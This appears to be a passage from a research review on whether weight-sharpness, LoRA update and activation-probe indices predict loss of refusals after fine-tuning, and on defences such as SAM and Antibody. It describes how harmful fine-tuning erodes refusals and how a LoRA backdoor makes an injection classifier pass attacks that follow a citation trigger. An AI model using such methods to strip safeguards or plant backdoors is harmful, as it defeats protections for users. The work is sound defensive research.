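η_c = the smallest η > 0 at which L(θ − ηd) > L(θ), and critical sharpness = 2/η_c.

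The search doubles or halves a trial learning rate until the loss crosses its starting value, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. After the first measurement, this usually takes five or six forward passes, which compute the loss without gradients. Standard Hessian methods need second derivatives, which fast attention software often can't compute.

If the loss is close to quadratic, critical sharpness is approximately dᵀHd / gᵀd, where g is the gradient. For plain gradient descent, d equals g and the result is the curvature along the gradient. If two weights have equal gradients and curvatures of 100 and 1, critical sharpness is 50.5, while the largest eigenvalue is 100. An optimiser such as Adam rescales the gradient, so it gives a different value for the same weights. Critical sharpness is therefore comparable only between models trained with the same optimiser and similar settings.

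Kalra's team compared critical sharpness with Hessian estimates on a small image network and a language model with about 100 million weights. Critical sharpness tracked the estimates well in the language model. In the image network, when each step used the whole dataset, it stayed almost constant early in training while the Hessian's largest eigenvalue climbed. The team then measured critical sharpness on released checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, where it fell at first and then rose through the rest of pretraining. They had no Hessian estimate for comparison at that scale. They also used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones and, because they didn't have the optimiser's original internal state, ran 100 steps to build up a substitute.

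Relative sharpness takes the step from one loss and finds the learning rate at which that step starts to raise a second loss. Kalra and colleagues used it to decide how much general web text to mix into mathematics training for OLMo-2 7B. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative sharpness for web text was about ten times that for other tasks. The curves for the different tasks crossed at about 70% web text, which they took as the best compromise. When they trained the model on a billion tokens of each mixture, the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge was at about 60% web text.

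The measurement takes little compute and gives a useful prediction, but the same experiment suggests that sharpness is not always bad. Mathematics scores were highest with little web text and a learning rate above the point where the loss on web text would rise, while general-knowledge scores were highest with a learning rate below that point.

The relative version needs to be changed before it is applied to refusals. If the refusal loss is at a minimum, as Springer's theory assumes, even a tiny step along a curved direction raises it. The critical learning rate is then zero and the relative sharpness is infinite, whether the curvature is 100 or 0.01. The same happens when a fine-tuning step directly opposes refusals. In practice, the search would keep halving the rate until it reached its limit of 40 rounds or the change in loss became too small for the computer to register.

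A researcher could instead measure how far the model can move before the refusal loss rises by a fixed amount, such as 0.01. The quadratic formula gives a distance of 0.014 along a direction with a curvature of 100 and 1.4 along one with a curvature of 0.01. This measure would separate the two cases, but the researcher would have to justify the chosen rise in loss and test the measure on refusals. Kalra's team worked with general text, mathematics and knowledge questions.

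### Why LoRA needs its own threshold

LoRA introduces its own rescaling problem. Doubling one of its two thin matrices, B, and halving the other, A, leaves the model unchanged but changes the curvature with respect to each matrix. Adaptive sharpness, which limits how far each weight can move in proportion to its size, doesn't help at the start of training. B begins at zero, so it can't move, and moving A has no effect while B is zero. The measured sharpness is therefore exactly zero for every model and every loss. Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring the change in the full weight matrix.

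Those changes also differ in kind between the two methods. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. They call a vector yⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it is unlike every vector xᵢ of the original:

maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε,

where ε is a chosen threshold. They usually looked for intruders among the ten strongest vectors. A vector can be unlike every member of a complete set of directions if it is spread thinly across them. One spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

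LoRA fine-tunes of LLaMA2-7B contained intruders at ranks up to at least 256, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. At rank 2,048, LoRA training on mathematics produced none. The number of intruders also depended on the learning rate and on alpha, a setting that multiplies the LoRA update. In a model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth's team shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its original size. This removed a third of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%, which is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting.

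The number of intruders can't be used to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend choosing the model with fewer intruders when two models perform a task equally well. Applying that rule to a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one would usually mean choosing the fully fine-tuned model, even though full fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting in their experiments. LoRA forgot more only in some cases, such as at high learning rates.

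Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain much of the difference between the methods. From the singular values of an original weight matrix, they calculate how strong a single new direction must be to emerge as an intruder. The critical multiple of a LoRA update is

s* = (threshold of the matrix) / (largest singular value of the update),

so an update with s* below 1 should already have produced an intruder. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of matrices. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing each adapter's median measured value did just as well. But the guess requires measurements from the finished adapter, and it can't tell which matrices contain intruders. The formula separated those matrices from the others with an average AUC of 0.89.

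Measured by the participation ratio, full fine-tuning spread its updates over about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA concentrated a similar amount of change in far fewer directions, and its strongest new direction often crossed the threshold.

Base models differed just as much. With the same LoRA recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's matrices, 8% to 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and 91% of Mistral's. Halving the learning rate cut the share of Mistral matrices past their threshold from 91% to 27%. A fixed limit on update size would therefore be too strict for some models and too loose for others.

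Both studies measured the loss of general abilities, so neither provides a threshold for safety. Springer's team suggest that intruders, which are new directions in a weight matrix, may explain why the Overlap Score failed under LoRA, but this is untested. Refusals need not be sensitive to these directions. The team also trained the LoRA models for three passes over the data and the fully fine-tuned ones for one, so the difference in results may not come from the method alone. Until someone separates these causes, developers need to set a threshold for each combination of base model and training method, using harmless fine-tunes with similar settings.

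### What a reported index should state

To reproduce a sharpness or concentration score, another group needs the following details:

- the exact models before and after fine-tuning, the number format of their weights, and whether the score describes the whole update or LoRA's separate factors
- the training method, optimiser, learning rate and number of passes, plus the rank, alpha and choice of matrices for LoRA
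- the prompts and answers behind any loss, including the system prompt, the number of examples, and whether the answers came from a dataset or from the model
- whether the calculation sums or averages over tokens
- the matrix (Hessian, true Fisher or empirical Fisher), the treatment of interactions between weight matrices, and the method of combining their scores
- the size and random seed of any projection, and any correction for the scale of weights or outputs
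- for critical sharpness, the batch size, the optimiser's internal state and the precision of the search
- the scores of harmless fine-tunes with the same settings, their spread across random seeds, and a noise baseline for measures of concentration

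## Do the indices predict harm better than simpler signals?

A reproducible score may still fail to predict which fine-tuned models stop refusing harmful requests. Even a score that predicts this is worth computing only if it does so better than simpler signals, such as the length of the update, the kind of training data, or the model's answers to a few hundred harmful requests.

### What a fair test needs

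Researchers should choose an index and its threshold before they measure harm, so that they can't try many formulas and keep whichever fits best. They also need many fine-tuned models that still refuse harmful requests, because false alarms can occur only on those. To show with 95% confidence that an index has a false-alarm rate below 1%, they would have to test 299 such models and get no false alarms.

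Some of the fine-tunes should come from base models and datasets that weren't used to design the index. Public models are a harder test than a laboratory's own runs, because different people made them in different ways. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies 14 public models from the Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B families, some of them deliberately unsafe. The sample favours well-documented models, so it isn't random.

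The kind of training data is a strong predictor of harm. Earlier research had found that instruction-style data affect safety differently from task-style data, such as mathematics problems. Cao and colleagues made 105 LoRA fine-tunes of seven chat models, and 57 of them weakened refusals, meaning that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. A rule that flagged every fine-tune on instruction-style data would have caught 54 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 48, an accuracy of 89% without using the weights.

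No rule based only on the model and dataset could be perfect, because changing the random seed alone moved a fine-tune across the 10-point line in 4 of the 40 model-dataset combinations that Cao's team trained with LoRA. The 40 include combinations with an eighth model.

The table compares the main studies of sharpness and concentration with this standard.

| Study and index | Fine-tunes tested for harm | Threshold fixed in advance | Tested on new models or kinds of data | Compared with update length |
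|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigating the Safety Landscape*: VISAGE | 8, from two models | No threshold | No | No |
| Springer and colleagues: Overlap Score | 28, from two models | No threshold | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues: rise in sharpness | 1 | No threshold | No | No |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues: spectral detector | 300, from three models | Yes | New random seeds only | Yes |
| Altaf: concentration | None | No threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable |

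None of these studies meets the whole standard. The spectral detector comes closest, but it was used to find planted backdoors, and ordinary adapters were assumed to be safe. A plain safety test before fine-tuning is an obvious alternative to VISAGE, since it ranked Llama-2 and Vicuna in the same order.

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor isn't in the table because it judges individual requests, not whole fine-tunes.

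### Update size in backdoored adapters

A test of LoRA backdoors shows that a very simple signal can work well on one model and easily fail on another. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which try to smuggle instructions into a model. The backdoor made the model label an attack as harmless when a citation of a technical standard came before it. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 95%.

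The detection test used 34 adapters, of which 4 were clean and 30 had between 15 and 24 poisoned examples. For each of the 196 weight matrices that LoRA changed, Lelle calculated

size = ‖ΔW‖ / √(number of rows × number of columns),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the length of the matrix's update. The best index was the standard deviation of these sizes across the matrices, which was higher in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one. Lelle then repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 7B with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The table gives each feature's AUC on the two models.

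| Feature | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of update sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Average size, feed-forward matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 |
| Average size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 |
| Spectral entropy, feed-forward matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 |
| Participation ratio, all matrices | 0.775 | 0.579 |

A group of other concentration features scored only 0.52 to 0.64 on the 1.5B model. Lelle concludes that the data decisively rule out the idea that a backdoor occupies a few strong directions. That conclusion is too strong, because spectral entropy in the feed-forward matrices was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the idea predicts. Its AUC was 0.917, though size was still the better signal.

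The perfect separation on the smaller model is unlikely to be luck. A feature unrelated to poisoning would put the four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones once in 46,376 cases, and Lelle tried only 19 features. However, four clean adapters are far too few to set a threshold. If Lelle sets it at the highest clean value, the next clean adapter has a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. The comparison also lacks adapters trained with a similar number of extra harmless examples, so any unusual addition to the data might also produce the larger spread.

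On the 7B model, the random seed affected the index more than poisoning did. Poisoning raised the index by an average of 0.53 millionths, while the standard deviation among clean adapters was 2.1 millionths. On the 1.5B model, the average increase was 4.6 millionths and the standard deviation was 1.1 millionths. The 7B adapters with 15 poisoned examples had 96% attack success but the same average index as clean ones, so weak backdoors alone don't explain the index's failure on that model.

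Thresholds also depended on the LoRA rank. Size still separated clean from poisoned adapters on the 1.5B model at ranks 8 and 32, but the threshold chosen at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A different base model, Llama 3.2 1B, required a different feature. The spread of sizes fell to an AUC of 0.56, while average size separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, an uninformative feature would do that by chance one time in 20.

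Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the opposite ranking of features, with update length the weakest and concentration much stronger. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task, but their benign adapters came from eight datasets, which probably produced updates of many lengths and hid any effect of poisoning on length. They also used only attention matrices from one layer, whereas Lelle found that poisoning enlarged feed-forward updates by 1.9% to 2.9% and attention updates by only 0.4% to 1.4%.

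A test of the model's behaviour transferred to other models better than any of the weight statistics. Lelle put a set of phrases in front of attack prompts and checked whether any phrase made the model label the prompts harmless. A threshold set on the 1.5B model correctly classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters tested. The test worked best when the set included phrases similar to the trigger. Without them, it caught 83% to 87% of poisoned 1.5B adapters with no false alarms, and one of its two statistics failed completely on a different trigger.

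### SQSD and the risk of each training example

To help developers identify risky data before training, Wang and colleagues propose SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation), which gives each training example a risk score. It reuses their danger direction D and safety direction S, which come from reference models trained on harmful answers and on preferences for safe answers, respectively.

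For each example z, the team calculates the change ΔW(z) that one gradient step on the example would make to every matrix with a LoRA update. The score is

SQSD(z) = Σₘ [cos(ΔWₘ(z), Dₘ) − cos(ΔWₘ(z), Sₘ)],

where m runs over the matrices. If an example's step has a cosine of 0.03 with danger and −0.01 with safety in one matrix, that matrix adds 0.04 to the score. The cosine removes the length of the step, which matters because short answers otherwise tend to get high scores. Without this correction, the method performed far worse.

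To test the scores, Wang's team formed five groups of 1,000 examples from each dataset, from highest risk to lowest. They fine-tuned a separate model on each group with LoRA, then measured attack success on harmful questions. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly, the rates fell in the order SQSD predicted, from 79.8% to 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%.

The experiment covered all 12 combinations of three models, two datasets and two sources of harmful answers, BeaverTails and Aegis. In 10 of the 12 tests, attack success fell from each of the five groups to the next. Groups in random order would show this pattern in only one test in 120 on average, so the scores do contain information about risk.

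The advantage over a simpler data check is less clear. Wang's team also ranked examples with a ready-made reward model, which scores the safety of text. The table shows the percentage-point gap in attack success between the riskiest and safest groups.

| Model and data | SQSD, BeaverTails | SQSD, Aegis | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 68.7 | 42.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 47.6 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
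| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 75.1 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.5 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 44.9 | 43.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 29.8 | 38.9 | 18.2 |
| Average | 55.3 | 44.5 | 43.8 |

With BeaverTails, SQSD beat the reward model in every case. With Aegis, SQSD had a smaller gap than the reward model in four of the six cases and nearly the same average. SQSD ranked the middle groups much better with either source, since the reward model put all five groups in the right order only once. A developer who only wants to remove the worst examples might therefore do almost as well with the reward model, but one who wants to grade a whole dataset has good reason to use SQSD.

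The choice of starting weights also helps SQSD somewhat. Wang's team calculates the gradients at weights where safety changes quickly. They find these weights by measuring the safety of altered models and of checkpoints from a fine-tune, so the scores depend partly on earlier measurements of harm. Using less sensitive weights reduced the gap for Qwen on Dolly from 68.7 to 37.3 points.

Transfer tests avoid much of this problem, because they use scores from one model to choose data for another. In all five tests, attack success never rose from one group to the next safer one, though two middle groups tied on Qwen3-14B:

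| Scores from | Model trained on the groups | Riskiest group | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 55.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 10.7% | 2.6% |

This is better evidence of generalisation than any in the sharpness studies. The ranking transferred more reliably than the level of risk did. The examples rated safest using Qwen left Llama with a 28% attack success rate, whereas groups selected using Llama's own BeaverTails scores left it below 5%.

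Wang and colleagues also show that, to first order, an example's movement along the danger direction is proportional to how much its loss falls between the original model and the harmful reference model. By this measure, an example is risky if the harmful model assigns its answer a higher probability than the original model does. Comparing the two losses takes less compute than SQSD because it requires no gradients, so it would be a useful baseline, with a correction for answer length.

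SQSD ranks training examples but doesn't score a finished fine-tune. Adding up its scores across a dataset would ignore the learning rate, the number of passes and any interaction between examples.

### Other checks on the training data

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict the unsafe-answer rate itself. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on a benign instruction set with no safety topics, the actual rate was 44.85% and the predicted rate was 52.10%. For a set that included safety discussions, the actual rate was 41.85% and the predicted rate was 47.25%.

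The method put the two datasets in the right order and correctly predicted that both rates would rise. But its predicted rates were off by 7.3 and 5.4 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by only 4.1 and 1.1 points.

Another possible signal is the similarity between the original safety training data and the later fine-tuning data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that refusals lasted better when the two datasets were less similar. The company that aligned the model can measure this similarity, but an outside developer usually doesn't have the safety data.

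*DataShield* (2026) calculates risk scores and filters the data beforehand, without access to the model that will be trained, so the filtered set can be reused for different models. It reports lower attack success on Alpaca and Dolly under two judges, with usefulness close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. This tests whether filtering works, which is easier than predicting how unsafe a particular fine-tune will become.

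### Expected Safety Impact

Some methods rank weights instead of training examples. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, define the Expected Safety Impact of a weight θᵢ as

ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ|.

Here S is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful prompts, as scored by a judge model, and σ estimates how much the weight typically varies. The gradient measures how strongly S responds to the weight, and multiplying it by σ accounts for how much the weight is likely to change. A weight with a gradient of 0.5 and a σ of 0.01 scores 0.005, while one with a gradient of 0.2 and a σ of 0.04 scores 0.008, so the second ranks higher despite its smaller gradient.

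Normally, gradients can't pass through a model's written answer because each token is a discrete choice. Qi and Wu's team replace each choice with a smooth mixture of tokens and pass that to the judge. They estimate σ from a single copy of the model rather than a history of fine-tunes, so it may differ from the changes a particular dataset would cause.

The ranking was tested by adding random noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights. The table shows attack success on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

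| Model | Before noise | Random 1% | Best rival ranking | Top 1% by ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.2% |

The rankings used prompts from AdvBench, so the HarmBench results came from a different set of requests. Those results are good evidence that ESI finds weights that refusals depend on.

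It is less certain why ESI works. In its formula, safety changes in proportion to the change in a weight. But if the noise is centred on zero, the effects of raising and lowering weights should cancel on average. The consistent rise in attack success must come largely from curvature or other effects that the formula leaves out. ESI also depends on S having some slope, so every weight would score zero at the perfect safety optimum assumed in Springer's theory.

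The ranking can still help choose which weights to train. When Qi and Wu's team fine-tuned Llama3-8B on mathematics using only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores, attack success rose from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% raised it to 26.1% and gave almost the same mathematics accuracy.

ESI can't rank finished fine-tunes, because its formula doesn't contain an update. Adding up the scores of the changed weights wouldn't solve this, because the absolute value removes the sign, and an update that strengthens refusals would get the same total as its exact reverse. The formula behind ESI suggests a better starting point: multiply each weight's gradient by its actual change and add the results with their signs. Researchers would then have to test this sum's predictions on complete fine-tunes.

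### Reading harmfulness from a model's internal state

Cao and colleagues come closest to ranking finished fine-tunes well, but they use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a request. For each layer of the aligned model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the probes unchanged to all 138 fine-tunes. They trained the probes on 432 requests of each kind and evaluated them on another 288.

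They measured how far apart the probe's scores were for the two kinds of request:

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / pooled standard deviation,

retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before fine-tuning.

A retention of 1 means the probe separates the requests as well as it did in the aligned model. Cao's team summarised each model by the median over its deeper layers.

Retention depended heavily on the token at which it was measured. At the last token of the user's request, it was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every fine-tune, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. These models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A chat model's input ends with a few template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model computes the start of its answer at the last of them. At that token, median retention was 0.38 in fine-tunes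 that had weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others.

Across all 138 fine-tunes, retention at the last template token had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful compliance. Within single models, the correlations ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. In all eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusals had lower retention than every fine-tune that kept them.

The probe also worked in cases where the data-type rule failed. Mathematics training unexpectedly weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B, and those fine-tunes had the lowest retention of any LoRA fine-tunes. When different seeds put fine-tunes on opposite sides of the 10-point line, the one with weakened refusals always had lower retention.

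Fine-tuning changes the last template token in general, so Cao's team used a control probe that detected whether a request was long, a property unrelated to harm. This probe's retention also fell, to 0.58 where refusals weakened and 0.72 where they held, but it completely separated the two groups in only two of the eight models. The harmfulness probe therefore captured more than the general change.

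A single threshold wouldn't work for every model. All nine Qwen3-32B fine-tunes that weakened refusals had retention between 0.57 and 0.76. Five Gemma fine-tunes that raised compliance by at most 8 points had retention between 0.42 and 0.50. A threshold of 0.55 would pass all nine Qwen models and flag all five Gemma models. Before setting a threshold, a developer would need to make reference fine-tunes of the same base model and test their refusals.

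Retention can also be measured only once training has begun. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This drop could provide an early warning, but the result comes from one seed per model. A developer would also need to know how far retention falls by the same step in runs that stay safe.

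The probe is much closer to a behavioural test than a weight index is, because it needs harmful prompts and reads the model at the point where its answer starts. It uses one pass through the model per request instead of a written answer and a judge. A useful baseline would be the refusal margin that Guo and colleagues used, which compares the scores of refusal and compliance tokens at the same point. Testing against this baseline would show how much information the probe adds to the token scores.

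### When a direct test is enough

A direct test can already detect a broad loss of refusals with little compute. If harmful compliance rises from 1% to 11%, a developer who sends 288 requests would expect about 32 harmful answers instead of 3. At the limit of 128 tokens per answer that Cao's team used, the test produces fewer than 37,000 tokens. A weight index would have to be very accurate to replace this test.

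An index could help more where direct tests are weak. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can be slow, expensive and open to gaming. Tests may also miss a backdoor unless they include something like its trigger. A platform hosting thousands of fine-tunes may want a quick way to decide which to test first.

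Even an apparently accurate index would raise many false alarms on such a platform. Suppose it hosts 10,000 fine-tunes and 1% are unsafe. An index that catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| Total | 476 | 9,524 | 10,000 |

Only 17% of the flagged models would be unsafe. The same index would look much better in a typical experiment, where harmful fine-tunes are common. If 61% of the models were unsafe, as in Cao and colleagues' set, 97% of the flagged models would be unsafe.

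The index could still save a lot of testing on the platform. Testing only the flagged models with 288 requests each would take about 137,000 answers, compared with 2.9 million for all 10,000 models. But the 20 unsafe models that the index did not flag would go untested.

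## Does lowering sharpness keep a model safe?

Most of the evidence so far comes from checking whether sharpness and harm rise together in the same models. Interventions are a stronger test. If high curvature makes a model lose its refusals, lowering the curvature should help the model keep them, as long as the rest of the fine-tune stays the same. Researchers have tried this during pretraining, safety training and benign fine-tuning. The models were usually safer or forgot less, but most of the methods flatten a loss other than the refusal loss, and some probably also change the size of the update.

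### Training at the worst nearby point

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers it at the worst point within a small distance ρ:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ].

Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it. The program computes the gradient g and moves the weights uphill by

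ε = ρ g / ‖g‖.

It then computes a second gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original ones:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ε),

where η is the learning rate. Because of the second gradient, SAM takes roughly twice as much computation per step as ordinary training, as Watts and colleagues point out.

If the largest curvature at a minimum is λ, the worst loss within a distance ρ of it is about ½ρ²λ higher than the loss at the minimum. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and training can reach either of two minima. One has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, so its worst nearby loss is about 0.125. The other has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, so its worst nearby loss is about 0.101. SAM favours the flatter minimum, although ordinary training would favour the sharper one.

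SAM flattens only the loss the developer gives it, so using it while fine-tuning on Alpaca flattens the loss on Alpaca's answers but not the loss on refusals.

### Adaptive SAM and LoRA during benign fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues repeated their Alpaca experiments with LoRA and with an adaptive form of SAM, which scales each weight's shift by the weight's size. The table shows attack success, averaged over two random seeds. "Full" means ordinary full fine-tuning.

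| Starting model | Full, 100 examples | Adaptive SAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 examples | Adaptive SAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, baseline | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, Align-256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, Align-10k | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, baseline | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
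| Qwen, Align-256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

LoRA and adaptive SAM both helped after 100 examples, LoRA far more. Guo's team conclude that the protection weakens as the dataset grows. LoRA's benefit did shrink in all six models, though it still lowered attack success by 16 to 49 percentage points after 5,000 examples. Adaptive SAM's benefit shrank in five models, and in one of them, the Qwen baseline, it disappeared. It didn't shrink in the heavily aligned Llama model, where it was 17.5 points after 100 examples and 18.2 after 5,000.

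The three methods used different training settings. Adaptive SAM used the same learning rate as ordinary fine-tuning but batches of 10 examples instead of 20, so it took 50 steps on the small dataset instead of 25. The extra steps probably don't explain the benefit, since more steps normally do more damage, but smaller batches also make the gradients noisier. LoRA used batches of 32 and a learning rate four times as high, though the rates aren't comparable because LoRA trains different parameters.

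Guo and colleagues attribute both benefits to lower sharpness near the model's output, but they report curvature only for the baseline, aligned and fully fine-tuned models, not for those trained with adaptive SAM or LoRA. The experiment therefore shows that these two methods preserved refusals, but not that they did so by lowering sharpness.

Guo's team measured a reduction in refusal sharpness only after safety training, which lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers of Align-10k. This lower sharpness did not consistently protect the model during LoRA fine-tuning. After 100 Alpaca examples, Align-10k complied with 11.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.4% for the much sharper baseline. But after 5,000 examples, Align-10k complied with 31.2%, compared with 44.8% for the baseline.

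### Antibody and the loss on harmful answers

Other defences act before the developer releases the model. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its chat model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. During safety training, the company lowers the loss on refusals as usual. It also flattens the loss on compliant answers to the same harmful requests, L_harm. Their measure of sharpness is

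S(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ.

SAM guards against a rise in a loss when the weights change slightly, whereas S measures the largest fall that such a change can cause. Harmful fine-tuning lowers L_harm, so Nguyen's team want a model that is unlikely to give harmful answers and becomes barely more likely to do so after a small change to its weights.

Each step of safety training follows the direction

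∇L_align + λₜ ∇S, with λₜ = max{0, (aₜ − ∇S · ∇L_align) / ‖∇S‖²},

where L_align is the loss on refusals and aₜ is the progress on S that the step must make. If the ordinary safety gradient already makes that much progress, λₜ is zero and the step is an ordinary one.

Despite its name, S depends more on slope than on curvature. For small ρ,

S ≈ ρ‖g‖ − ½ρ²κ,

where g is the gradient of L_harm and κ is the curvature along it. The main term is the size of the gradient. Higher curvature even lowers S, because the loss then levels off sooner on the way down. Antibody therefore tests whether a gentle slope on harmful answers protects a model, and not whether low curvature does. The team's own measurements fit this reading. After Antibody's safety training, harmful examples produced smaller gradients than after ordinary safety training, and smaller ones than benign examples did.

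Antibody has two other parts. During fine-tuning, it gives each example i in a batch the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ), where r = log [p(answer | request) / p(refusal | request)].

If a batch contains two examples with scores of 2 and −2, the first gets 98% of the weight. An aligned model gives harmful answers low scores, so it learns little from them. The other part happens during safety training. The program simulates a step of harmful training, then teaches the model to refuse, starting from the resulting weights.

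In the main test, Nguyen's team used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them GSM8K problems and 20% harmful. A moderation model then checked the tuned model's answers to 699 malicious prompts. The team added the parts of Antibody one at a time.

| Method | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| + flattening L_harm | 13.0% | 16.0% |
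| + weighting examples | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| + refusals after a simulated harmful step | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Flattening alone removed a little under half of the harmful answers. It came before the other parts of the method, and the team don't report how well those parts work without it. In the same test, 0.6% of Qwen-2-7B's answers were harmful with the full method, compared with 14.5% after ordinary training. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.9% and 32.1%.

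The results were weaker on instruction-style data. On a mixture of AlpacaEval instructions and harmful examples, Antibody reduced Llama-2's harmful answers from 39.5% to 24.2%. Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety data, reduced them to 11.4%. The team ran this test only once, with 100 passes over the data.

Flattening alone also seems to protect less as a model is fine-tuned on more examples. *Antibody* includes results for Booster, an earlier defence that uses the same flattening term at a constant strength. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the share of harmful answers under Booster was 1.6% after 500 examples, 9.1% after 1,000 and 44.5% after 2,500. A gentle slope at the start delays harmful learning, but the slope can steepen once the weights start to change.

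These experiments provide little evidence about benign fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama-2 on GSM8K without harmful examples, only 2.1% of its answers were harmful after ordinary training, compared with 1.0% with Antibody. A test on clean Alpaca or Dolly data, which can do much more damage, would be more informative.

There is also weak evidence that a defence can reduce harmful content without preserving refusals. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Booster with Vaccine, which trains a model to withstand shifts in its internal state. After a harmful fine-tune, the combination had the best moderation score, but Booster alone refused more prompts (five of ten). Each setting was run only once.

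### Flattening one per cent of the neurons

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) use SAM to flatten a loss more closely related to refusals, the loss from preference training on pairs of safer and less safe answers. They argue that flattening the loss across all weights is wasteful, because safety depends on a small part of the network, and that it can make the model less adaptable to unfamiliar requests.

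To find the relevant part, they train a linear probe on the last layer's internal state to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. They score each feed-forward neuron by how closely its output aligns with the probe's direction. Shifting only the highest-scoring neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the preference loss. SAM's uphill step then moves only the top 1% of neurons, but the update that follows can still change every weight.

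The table gives attack success rates for this choice and three others on Llama-3-8B, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference training. MD-Judge and Nvidia's safety model judged the answers, and the unfamiliar requests came from four other benchmarks.

| SAM's uphill step applies to | Familiar, MD-Judge | Familiar, Nvidia | Unfamiliar, MD-Judge | Unfamiliar, Nvidia |
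|---|---|---|---|---|
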